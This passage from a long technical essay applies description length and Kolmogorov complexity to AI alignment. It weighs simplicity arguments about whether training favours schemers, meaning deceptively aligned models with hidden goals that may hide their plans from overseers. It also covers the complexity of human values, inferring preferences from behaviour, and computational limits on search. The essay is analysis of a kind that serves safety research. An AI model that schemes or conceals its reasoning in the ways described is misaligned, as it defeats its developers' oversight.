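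Carlsmith then sets this estimate aside, because nobody thinks a schemer could do without the concept of honesty. A schemer has to understand what its trainers reward. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to pursue a concept the model already has, and this may be tiny. The concept of wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does. Once a model has both concepts, the instruction "go for that" is the same whichever one "that" refers to.

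One concept takes more bits to point to than another only if its address is longer. Carlsmith imagines an internal database in which concepts that are easier to represent come earlier. If pleasure is at location 15 and wabi-sabi at location 125,355, their addresses have 4 and 17 binary digits. (A full description also needs a few bits to mark where each address ends.) The 13-bit difference is far smaller than any plausible difference in complexity between the concepts themselves.

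Schemers might still have an advantage because many goals could motivate scheming, and some of them may have short addresses. In Carlsmith's example, the developers' goal is at location 12,634 (14 binary digits) and reward is at location 35,364 (16 digits), while some goal that leads to scheming is among the first hundred (at most 7 digits). Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, although the database is only a toy picture.

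The second estimate gives an upper limit on the advantage. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so a reasonably efficient addressing system uses no more than 50 bits on average. If the developers' goal has an address of roughly average length, specifying it takes at most 50 bits more than specifying the schemer's goal. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

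This ceiling applies only if the developers' goal is among the 2^50 concepts. If the model's concept of helpfulness differs from what the developers meant, a 50-bit address leads to the wrong goal, like the duckling's rule. Correcting the difference takes additional bits, which the ceiling doesn't limit.

### The same comparison, counted four ways

Suppose that every model has a world model of a billion bits and an optimizer of 100,000 bits. The developers' goal takes a million bits to specify from scratch, or 50 as a pointer into the world model. The schemer's goal takes 2,000 bits from scratch, or 10 as a pointer. These figures are made up, but they show how much the comparison depends on the method of counting. The schemer's goal is 998,000 bits shorter than the developers' if both are specified from scratch, but only 40 bits shorter if both are pointers.

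| Method of counting | Developers' goal | Schemer's goal | Schemer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals from scratch | 1,000,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 998,000 bits |
| World model shortens only the schemer's goal | 1,000,000 bits | 10 bits | 999,990 bits |
| World model makes both goals free | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both goals as pointers | 50 bits | 10 bits | 40 bits |

Counting both goals from scratch counts some bits twice, because the billion-bit world model already includes the million bits that describe the objective. It also double-counts some of the schemer's 2,000 bits, but the error is much larger for the more complex goal, so it biases the comparison in the schemer's favor.

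It is harder to notice when an author leaves out the length of already-known concepts for only one of the two models. The author may write the schemer's goal as "gold coins", which relies on the model's concept of a coin, but count a full definition of what people want in the aligned model's description length. The opposite mistake is to let the aligned model look up the objective in its world model but count a separate copy of it for the schemer.

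A third version of this mistake involves what a model encounters in training. Carlsmith notes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, we should expect schemers to have the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps "maximize hydrogen", even if training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training. One could explain such goals by supposing that a model needs fewer extra bits to pursue concepts that are important in training. But the developers' goal and reward are especially important in training, so the same reduction should apply to them.

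Counting zero bits for both goals omits the pointer, which specifies the piece of knowledge that guides a model's actions. People make this error when they argue that a model's knowledge already includes what we want, so making that its goal takes no extra bits. The schemer's knowledge also includes what we want, but a different piece of knowledge guides its actions. In the table, the pointer takes 40 more bits for the aligned model than for the schemer.

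Counting both goals as pointers is the correct method for these figures, and it removes all but 40 of the original 998,000 bits. The remaining 40 bits are hard to establish. For a world model of a billion bits, the chain rule's logarithmic error term is around 30 bits, unless we condition on the world model's shortest program. Estimates from two reasonable programming languages may also differ by hundreds of bits.

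### A tiny share of capacity can mean enormous odds

Carlsmith concludes that the differences in simplicity may be very small. A difference of 50 bits is negligible as a share of a trillion parameters, but under the universal prior it is a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. If training drew models at random with those odds, about one run in 10^15 would produce the aligned model and the rest would produce schemers. The first estimate, 999,999 parameters, is a millionth of the model's capacity, but at one bit per parameter it corresponds to a factor with 301,030 digits.

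Whether the share or the odds matter depends on why training favors simple algorithms. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses, which can raise the model's reward. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion would hardly raise it, so on this account the schemer's advantage is negligible. Hubinger's calculation instead treats simplicity as a prior, so 50 bits have the same effect in a model with a million parameters as in one with a trillion.

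Carlsmith can consistently call 50 bits small because he doesn't assume that training halves a model's probability for each extra bit. Someone who does assume this can't use the small share of capacity as reassurance, and needs evidence for the assumption before quoting odds of 10^15 to 1.

Hubinger's scale of "bits underwater" applies to the calculation with odds. On that scale, a gap of 10 bits is manageable and a gap of 10,000 is daunting, so 50 lies between them. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger guesses that having a model write out its reasoning and training it on what it writes gains about two bits, because this only eliminates schemers that reveal their plans, and the next simplest schemer hides them. Two bits would reduce odds of 10^15 to 1 by a factor of four.

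A commenter asked how Hubinger's estimates would change if training put two or four times as much pressure against deception. Hubinger answered that a factor of two or four is only one or two bits, and that a gap this small, in either direction, would be surprising for almost any kind of training. Hubinger believes that developers are at a disadvantage but says it is unclear how large it is.

### Do the world model and the optimizer really cancel?

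Once the goals differ by only 40 bits, the other parts have to match almost exactly in length. If a schemer's billion-bit world model had to be 0.00001% longer than an aligned model's, that would add 100 bits and reverse the result. The assumption that these parts are equal in length mattered much less when the goals appeared to differ by 998,000 bits.

They may not match. Kirk points out that a schemer has to plan over the long term, which may take a more capable world model and optimizer than acting well within one training episode. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to stop cooperating could take extra parameters, not just extra computing time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* sets aside such differences in how models choose their outputs, on the grounds that they are probably minor compared with the differences between cameras, but such a difference could still exceed 40 bits.

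Other differences would favor the schemer. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues that "care about apples in this episode but not others" is more complicated than "care about apples", so a model that ignores everything after the current episode needs a restriction that a schemer doesn't. Kirk replies that some goals learned in training make sense only within an episode. "Start wrapping up this attempt" is useful near the end of a task but has no obvious long-term version, so turning it into a schemer's goal may not be a small change.

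A trained network may not have separate parts to compare. Carlsmith considers "messy" models, in which goals, beliefs and abilities are tangled together, so that giving a model a different goal also changes how it thinks. Hubinger calls the three-part picture a simplification and expects real systems to be "a complex mess". To compare two such systems, an author would have to estimate the length of each entire model accurately enough to detect a difference of 40 bits in a billion.

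## What can description length say about human values?

The last comparison used a made-up figure of a million bits for specifying the developers' goal from scratch. The belief that the real figure is large owes much to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2007 that the judgments a person would make have a finite but not small Kolmogorov complexity. Many people have concluded from this that alignment must be hard. Others hope description length can help, because the shortest explanation of how people behave might reveal what they want.

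### The complexity-of-value argument

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI written to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". It can't ask for advice or collect more data about people, so everything it needs must be in it from the start. Yudkowsky claims that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, and that no goal with a short program would lead to acceptable results.

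Much of the evidence is a list, compiled by the philosopher William Frankena, of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often try to shorten such lists by arguing that one item is only a means to another, for example that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. Yudkowsky answers by imagining a very powerful agent that cares only about happiness. It could make a large number of brains and set each to maximum happiness, without giving anyone freedom. If that outcome seems bad, we don't value freedom only as a means to happiness, and a description of our values has to include both.

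Another part of the thesis is that no clever principle generates all the items on the list. Yudkowsky supports this with the counting argument, but it applies only to strings chosen at random, and human values aren't random. Past attempts to reduce all value to pleasure or some other principle have failed, which is better evidence, though not strong.

Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, for example because the missing part was the requirement that someone conscious live the life. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, questions how far either claim holds. Description length can't settle how fragile values are, because it doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A shortest program contains no redundancy, so changing one bit will usually ruin the output, whereas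 a textbook with a few misprints is still usable. The fragility of values therefore depends on how a system stores them.

### Complexity, conditional complexity and difficulty

Let V be a complete description of human values, and let D be some data, such as everything people have written or the parameters of a pretrained language model. The argument can conflate K(V), K(V|D) and the difficulty of making a system act on V, which isn't a description length.

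Because of Yudkowsky's condition about not looking at humans, the thesis applies only to K(V), and K(V|D) could be much smaller. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a page from Arbital, a website that explains alignment concepts. According to the page, a rule for working out V from evidence is plausibly much simpler than V itself, but as of 2017, someone had quickly found a fatal flaw in every such rule proposed.

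LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a "random AGI" (a randomly chosen artificial general intelligence) is highly unlikely to maximize human values because their Kolmogorov complexity, K(V), is high. This is true if coin tosses choose the system's goal, but then the complexity of values hardly matters, since even values that took only 100 bits to describe would come up about once in 10^30 draws. By the same reasoning, developers couldn't get an AI to do anything that takes 100 bits to describe.

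Training doesn't pick programs at random, and it routinely finds much longer ones. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the conditional complexity of a task given a language model, which they define as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task. The program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. No one can compute this length, so they built programs out of compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights or compressed prompts, and counted the bits. The reference machine was a Python interpreter with all its libraries.

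The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of them. With a model that had only been pre-trained, reaching the best scores typically required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and further training cut this size by several orders of magnitude.

A program of 151 kilobytes is about 1.2 million bits long, so coin tosses would produce it with probability of about 2^−1,200,000. Ordinary fine-tuning can find such programs because the training data supply the bits, so a long description is not in itself an obstacle if the data contain it. However, a high score on instruction following doesn't show what goal a model has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they "adapt" models to tasks rather than "align" them, to avoid confusing performance with goals.

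*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It counts the bits needed to fix a language model's random choices so that the model outputs a particular string. Unlike K, this number is easy to compute given the model's next-token probabilities. The value of a prompt is the number of bits it saves. A good statement of human values might take few bits by this measure, but a model that can easily state our values doesn't necessarily pursue them.

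Barnett argues that developers have made progress on specifying human values as well as on getting models to understand them. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly, so developers might soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome is and use the answer as a value function. On this view, human values are so complex that an AI has to learn them instead of having programmers write them out, but that complexity is weak evidence about whether alignment is hard. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

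Yudkowsky replied that the thesis was about the complexity of what developers need to get into the AI, and that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to compute it. If that is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person also gets the button pressed. This reply doesn't refute Barnett's claim that K(V|D) has turned out to be manageable. But a small K(V|D) doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem either, since a short pointer to human values is useful only if training makes the system act on it.

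### The genome bound

The human genome seems to put an upper limit on K(V). It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. If a genome is enough to produce a human, and humans have human values, then a description of human values shouldn't need to be much longer than the genome.

But a genome alone doesn't produce a human. *Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA* lists some of what else is needed: the machinery inside cells, the separate DNA of the mitochondria, and a fertilized egg in a suitable environment such as a womb. Cells also switch genes on and off from moment to moment in response to signals from their surroundings, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains. Much of what people value depends on language, upbringing and history,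 which aren't in the genome.

A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compares the genome to the seed of a procedurally generated organism and argues that the algorithm that interprets DNA is more complex than the DNA. Another replies that procedural generation can't create useful design information from nothing. If a certain arrangement of blocks in *Minecraft* takes 100 bits to specify, someone would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find one that generates it.

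Both comments are compatible with the theory. The length of the genome limits the complexity of a human given the interpreter, and a limit without that condition has to include the interpreter's own length:

K(human) ≤ K(interpreter) + 775 megabytes + a small constant.

Protein folding adds little to the interpreter's length because it follows from physics, though simulating it takes a lot of computation. Nobody knows how many bits a working egg cell and its environment would add, but other mammals have very similar cells, so most of those bits aren't specific to humans. There is therefore still a limit on what human genes contribute to our values, given the rest of biology, though it doesn't include anything culture contributes.

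*How Much Information is in DNA?*, from Asimov Press, distinguishes several meanings of "information". The 775 megabytes are storage space, and the genome's Kolmogorov complexity may be lower. Genes make up barely 2% of the genome, or about 15 megabytes. But Quanta Magazine reports that gene regulation seems to involve some and perhaps much of the rest, so 15 megabytes isn't a safe upper limit.

A more serious gap is that the genome bound applies to people, not to their values. A program that grows simulated people produces behavior and brain states, and extracting V from these takes further instructions. If those instructions are long, K(V) could exceed the bound.

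K(V) could also be far below the bound. Yudkowsky considers a machine with perhaps 100 states that finds human values by re-running evolution until a species similar to humanity appears. The machine would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. Yudkowsky therefore counts only methods that are practical and morally acceptable, so a small K(V) wouldn't refute the thesis.

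### Dearnaley's estimate

Roger Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, accepts the genome's length as an upper bound on the description length of human values if computing power is unlimited, but wants a figure that developers could use. Dearnaley asks how much an AI slightly smarter than humans would need to know about people to start helping them without killing them, and then learn the rest.

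The low estimate is based on the knowledge zookeepers need to keep animals alive, which might fill ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, or roughly 100 megabytes. Dearnaley arrives at the same figure for parenting, where even a handful of good books, about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference. The high estimate allows for a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology, which would take about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with many illustrations. The estimates range from 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

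These figures are conditional complexities. They leave out the language model and the copy of the internet that Dearnaley gives the AI, because developers will have them anyway. But the AI then already has the text of many of these books, so their full length shouldn't count. If all ten thousand books were in its copy of the internet, a list of titles at 100 bytes each would take one megabyte, a millionth of the high estimate. Dearnaley suggests supplying much of the data as a bibliography, along with some way to translate human texts into the AI's concepts, but doesn't lower the estimate to match. In a comment under *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a reader similarly objects that the complexity of values given a snapshot of the internet is much lower and much more relevant.

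The estimate also covers only a starting point. Dearnaley suspects that a complete model of human values in a usable format would be "truly vast". A starting point is enough only if the AI is cautious, tries to improve its understanding, and can get minor things wrong without disaster. Dearnaley defends the last assumption by observing that some medical mistakes, such as treating colds with large doses of strychnine, kill quickly, but most do less harm. In a thought experiment, humans try to revive an extinct alien species by raising its children with the help of its books and videos. Dearnaley expects the humans would probably soon do better than abusive alien parents, perhaps after some terrible early mistakes. That seems plausible, but these humans want the children to do well. Making an AI want the same for us is a separate problem, and the estimate doesn't measure its difficulty.

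### Can the simplest explanation of behavior reveal what a person wants?

An AI might try to learn a person's values just by watching them. Once it could predict everything the person does, it would look for the simplest combination of desires and ways of thinking that produces this behavior, and take those desires to be the person's own. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some absurd explanations are always nearly as simple as the simplest one.

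They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

In one experiment, people offered different amounts of money for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security numbers. We would call this a bias, so our explanation puts it in the planner and leaves the person's desire for the goods unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that explain the same behavior:

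- The person wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π chooses and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Offering more after seeing a high number is then a desire, not a mistake.
- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π chooses and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the worst action.

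Let m be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most m + c bits. No compatible pair has a program shorter than m bits, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum. Observing the person for longer doesn't change this, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows π perfectly.

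A similar construction reverses any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the person might have the opposite desires and pursue them in the opposite way. This reversed pair takes at most c more bits to describe than the original.

These results depend on the choice of language, since a contrived one could encode the intended pair (the one we would consider reasonable) in two bits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which steps like applying a planner to a reward take few bits. They also argue that penalizing runtime as well as length wouldn't remove the problem.

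But a pair within c bits of the minimum may not be the simplest pair. If c is 100, the universal prior could still give the intended pair up to 2^100 times the probability of each degenerate one. To conclude that simplicity leads to the wrong answer, we also need to know that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this only as a conjecture, with three informal arguments.

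First, the intended pair contains a lot of detailed information about biases, such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's views of what counts as irrational differ across cultures and even change over one person's life, so choosing one decomposition takes information that isn't in the behavior. Finally, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to infer desires from behavior, and none has succeeded.

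### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the proof but argued that the intended pair could still be the simplest way to generate the policy, a possibility he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Every degenerate pair contains π, and the shortest way to write π might be to write p and R and apply p to R. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended one plus a few extra instructions, so a search for the shortest pair would find the intended one first.

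Kokotajlo thinks the informal arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, since human behavior is complex too. A pair contains more information than the policy, but it doesn't have to be longer, because any particular way of generating the policy also contains more information than the policy itself.

Armstrong answered that a program for the intended pair yields both the policy and a complicated table of biases, so it must be longer than a program for the policy alone unless some simple method computes the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a method, which Armstrong took as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo replied that this argument is circular, because if the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward.

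Kokotajlo is right about this step. If the hypothesis holds, one simple method is to search for the shortest program that outputs the policy, then read the planner and the reward off it. The instructions are short, and specifying the program's length so that the search can stop adds only a few bits. But no one could ever run this search on a human policy, so the failure to find a usable method is hardly evidence that no short one exists.

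The hypothesis may still be false. The most compact recipe for human behavior that we know of is a genome, a cell, an environment and the laws of physics, and no part of it is a reward function. One participant in the discussion would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behavior. Kokotajlo also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because a better theory of the mind will probably have many components. People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

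Armstrong and Kokotajlo also disagreed about the reversed pair. Armstrong said that simplicity can't distinguish a person's desires from their opposites. Kokotajlo objected that any theory in any field has a counterpart with two added changes that cancel out, and that Occam's razor still works because the changes take extra bits. This is a good reply to the degenerate pairs if the hypothesis is true, but a reversal doesn't always take extra bits. Engineers can describe the same system as maximizing a score or minimizing a penalty, and neither description has to be longer. The shortest program may contain a table of numbers that the person's choices keep low, and the program's length doesn't determine whether those numbers are penalties the person avoids or rewards the person perversely rejects.

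### What has to be assumed instead

People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some of these assumptions too. Armstrong thinks two bits of information are enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, but that pairs almost as bad would take their place. He thinks that adding enough information to exclude those as well would amount to defining the right pair by hand. If so, K(V|D) is still substantial even when D is a perfect record of everything a person would do.

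Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem and looked for the missing information elsewhere. Filan (2020) interviews Rohin Shah about an attempt to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem and uses cases where the rewards are known to learn how rewards lead to behavior. This helps only if the people whose rewards are unknown behave in similar ways. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no model of behavior will be completely right.

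Behavior also depends on what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when an observer is unsure of an agent's world model. But if we know what an agent wants, its behavior can reveal its beliefs. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets it to 1 with probability α. The agent switches treatments at the value of α where both seem equally good to it.

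Suppose that treatment A can work only if the variable is 1 and treatment B only if it is 0, and that the agent switches from B to A when α reaches 1/4. At that point, A can work with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Switching there implies that the agent believes A is three times as likely to cure the patient when the variable is 1 as B is when it is 0, but only if the agent values all cures equally and chooses optimally. An agent that considers the treatments equally effective but cares three times as much about cures from A would switch at the same point.

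## What does it cost to find what a short description picks out?

Kokotajlo's method for inferring a person's desires from the shortest program for their behavior takes a few lines to state, but nobody could ever run it. Description length doesn't measure the work of finding the thing described. "The plan that scores best" is the phrase that most often hides this work in arguments about AI.

Given a world model and a rule for scoring outcomes, the best plan has a very short description. A program can list all the possible plans, use the world model to predict where each one leads, and output the one with the highest score. The program might be only 200 bits long, however ingenious the winning plan is. But if a plan consists of 300 yes-or-no decisions, the program has to check 2^300 plans, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

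The hydrogen maximizer from Kirk's exchange with Hubinger simulates the consequences of every possible answer. With answers of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it must run 10^500 simulations of the distant future, particle by particle. This model may be a very short program, but training can't select it for doing well, because it would never finish its first answer.

A model that answers in seconds needs shortcuts, such as rules of thumb about which plans are worth considering, and specifying them takes more bits. An author who counts 200 bits for the optimizer and then assumes that it quickly finds excellent plans is counting the bits of a short, slow program while assuming the speed of a longer one.

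You can't tell from a goal's wording how hard the search is. "The shortest route between two towns" and "the shortest tour of all the towns" are similar phrases. A navigation app finds the first without listing every route. For the second, the traveling salesman problem, the best algorithms take roughly 2^n time for n towns, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Both examples describe the worst case, though, and Fortnow notes that existing solvers and neural networks may work well on the cases people care about.

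### The factors of a large number

Let p and q be two random primes of 1,024 bits each, and let N = pq. Describing the two primes takes about 2,000 bits, and so does describing N. Given N, however, a short program can find the factors by dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. The program might be 100 bits long and is the same for every N, so

K(p,q|N) = O(1),

which means that the length stays below a fixed constant however large N is. As far as Kolmogorov complexity is concerned, anyone who has N has the factors too.

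Running this program would take more than 2^1,000 divisions. Mathematicians have much faster methods, but no published method can factor a well-chosen number of this size on existing computers. Some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty, though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

The same problem can affect pointers into a world model. A world model may contain enough information to compute the developers' objective without already representing it, just as N contains enough to compute p. A 50-bit pointer is useful if it leads to a concept the model already represents, but if it only starts a computation the model can't finish, it is as useless as the 100-bit factoring program.

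### Charging for time

Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds a charge for runtime. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, define it (with the logarithm rounded up) as

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t over all programs p and times t such that p outputs x within t steps.

The logarithm is to base 2, so doubling the runtime raises Kt by as much as adding one bit to the program. A million zeros have a Kt of about 120 bits, 100 for the program and 20 for a million steps. For the factors of N, the trial-division program totals more than 1,100 bits, nearly all of them for runtime. A program that contains p and divides N by it has about the same total. By this measure, the 100-bit description saves almost nothing over writing out the answer, though faster factoring methods may lower the total.

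Kt also determines how long it takes to search for a program. Suppose we can quickly check an answer but don't know a program that finds one. We can't run programs to completion in order of length, because some never stop. Levin search, also called universal search, therefore works in phases. In phase k it runs every program of at most k bits, giving each program of L bits 2^(k−L) steps. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, describes this as trying programs in order of their Levin complexity, and adds that we sometimes have good reason to favor short programs over fast ones, or the reverse. Speed priors involve a similar choice about how to weight hypotheses.

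Since the programs are self-delimiting, their weights 2^−L add up to at most 1, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps. A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes by phase L + log t, rounded up. Together, the phases through that one take fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps, not counting the time spent checking answers.

Levin search is therefore slower than the best program by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. Theorists call it optimal for this reason, but the factor is about 2^L, where L is the program's length in bits. At 10^18 steps per second, 2^L steps take about a millisecond for a 50-bit program and about 40,000 years for a 100-bit one. Fine-tuning can find the million-bit programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured because it doesn't try programs one by one.

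### The chain rule with a time limit

The hard half of the chain rule is that no joint description of x and y is much shorter than a description of x followed by a description of y given x. The usual proof relies on an exhaustive search, so it doesn't work for programs with a time limit.

Suppose that every program must finish within an hour, and that the shortest such program for getting p and q from N takes 500 bits, because it has to contain part of one factor. Describing the factors first and then N takes about 2,000 bits, since a program can contain p and q and multiply them. Describing N first and then the factors takes about 2,500 bits, of which 2,000 are for N. Without a time limit, the two totals would be equal up to a small term. Mathematicians call this equality symmetry of information, because it implies that x contains about as much information about y as y does about x.

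Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. In the 1990s Luc Longpré, with Sarah Mocas and later with Osamu Watanabe, proved that if such functions exist, symmetry of information fails for time-bounded complexity.

As a simple example, suppose a function f never gives two inputs the same output. Let x be n random bits and let y = f(x).

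1. Describing x and y together takes about n bits, since f quickly turns x into y.
2. For most x, describing y alone also takes about n bits, since there are as many possible outputs as inputs.
3. If symmetry held, describing x given y would take the difference between these lengths, which is at most c log n bits for some constant c.
4. There are only about n^c programs that short. We could run each of them on y for the allowed time, apply f to every result, and keep the one that gives back y.

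This procedure would invert f efficiently, so if f is one-way, symmetry must fail. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) applies the same idea to programs that make random choices.

In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) also proved the converse. They used a probabilistic version of time-bounded complexity, in which a program can consult a shared random string. For this measure, symmetry fails on average if and only if one-way functions exist. Failing on average means that some efficient procedure generates pairs (x, y) for which symmetry often fails. Private-key encryption and digital signatures exist under exactly the same condition, so anyone who trusts them should expect the chain rule to fail for efficient programs.

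Longpré and Watanabe showed that symmetry holds for ordinary polynomial-time complexity if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Proving that symmetry fails would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which would be a major breakthrough. For Levin's Kt, symmetry fails without any unproven assumption. Goldberg and colleagues credit Ronneburger with proving this in 2004, and a 2026 paper extended the result to randomized programs.

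An author who subtracts the length of a world model from the estimated length of the whole model, and treats the remainder as the length of a usable goal, relies on the hard half of the chain rule. In the factoring example, the remainder is almost nothing, yet a program that recovers the factors within an hour needs 500 bits. An error of that size would be much larger than the schemer's remaining 40-bit advantage once both goals were pointers.

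### Can one short program learn everything simple?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable program can learn to predict every pattern much more complex than itself. Finding one short program is therefore not enough to predict every simple pattern if some of those patterns are much more complex than the program.

Legg considers programs that read the beginning of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much computing time and data it uses. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n − c bits, where c is a fixed constant.

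To prove this, we can take any predictor and construct a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous ones. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. The predictor never learns this sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, this one must have complexity greater than n, and the predictor must have complexity greater than n − c.

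The bound is nearly exact. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that generate infinite sequences. Legg's predictor contains h, which takes about n bits to write down. It runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then uses one that matches the data so far to predict the next symbol. For n = 1,000, the predictor has about 1,021 bits plus a constant. However, it may have to run 2^1,001 programs, and no general method computes h.

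Solomonoff's ideal predictor, based on the universal prior, learns every computable sequence and has a short definition, but it isn't computable. The definition specifies a predictor without providing a program that anyone can run. Legg's theorem still applies when the measure of complexity includes computation time, since reversing one guess takes little computation.

The theorem still constrains real AI systems only weakly. It implies that a predictor of a million bits fails on some sequence of about a million bits, but that sequence was constructed to defeat it. Simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 eventually learns a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a similar limit on programs that determine whether other programs halt, but doubts that it makes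 complexity a measure of intelligence, since small machines can generate whole universes and random noise has the highest complexity.

### Short programs that training can't find

Training is also a search through possible parameter settings for a model that does well, while a trained model may search for a plan each time it runs. The two searches can require very different amounts of computation. Nobody could run the hydrogen maximizer, whereas some other short programs run in a fraction of a second but are practically impossible to learn from examples.

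A pseudorandom function is one example. It uses a secret key of perhaps 128 bits to turn each input into a scrambled output. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient method can distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the whole program is 10,128 bits. Suppose we reveal the outputs for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. A predictor that uses the universal prior eventually stops making mistakes, but if the function is secure, no practical learner does noticeably better than chance. Even a learner that knows the code and lacks only the key may have to try 2^128 keys, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 keys per second.

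Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm miscalculates, for a non-negligible share of strings, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string within a fixed polynomial time limit. Unlike K, this length is computable, since exhaustive search finds it, but exhaustive search is too slow to be practical.

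Parity functions are hard to learn for a different reason. A parity function on 100 input bits outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. Describing the subset takes 100 bits. An algorithm designed for parity functions can find the subset from somewhat more than 100 examples by solving linear equations. But any two different subsets give the same output on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about only one of the 100 bits scores no better than a random guess.

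SGD works by making small changes that improve the score, but when the secret subset is large, the score gives almost no indication of which changes lead toward the answer. Networks can learn parities of a few bits, where there are far fewer subsets to distinguish. If some of the training answers are wrong, no solution satisfies all the linear equations, and nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

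These examples refute the general inference from "short" to "easy to learn". They don't show that training will miss goals like honesty or helpfulness, since nobody expects those to resemble a cipher. Anyone who argues that training will find a 10-bit pointer also needs a reason to think that gradual improvement leads to it. Whether trained networks tend toward short descriptions has to be tested by experiment.

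### Information for learners with limited computing power

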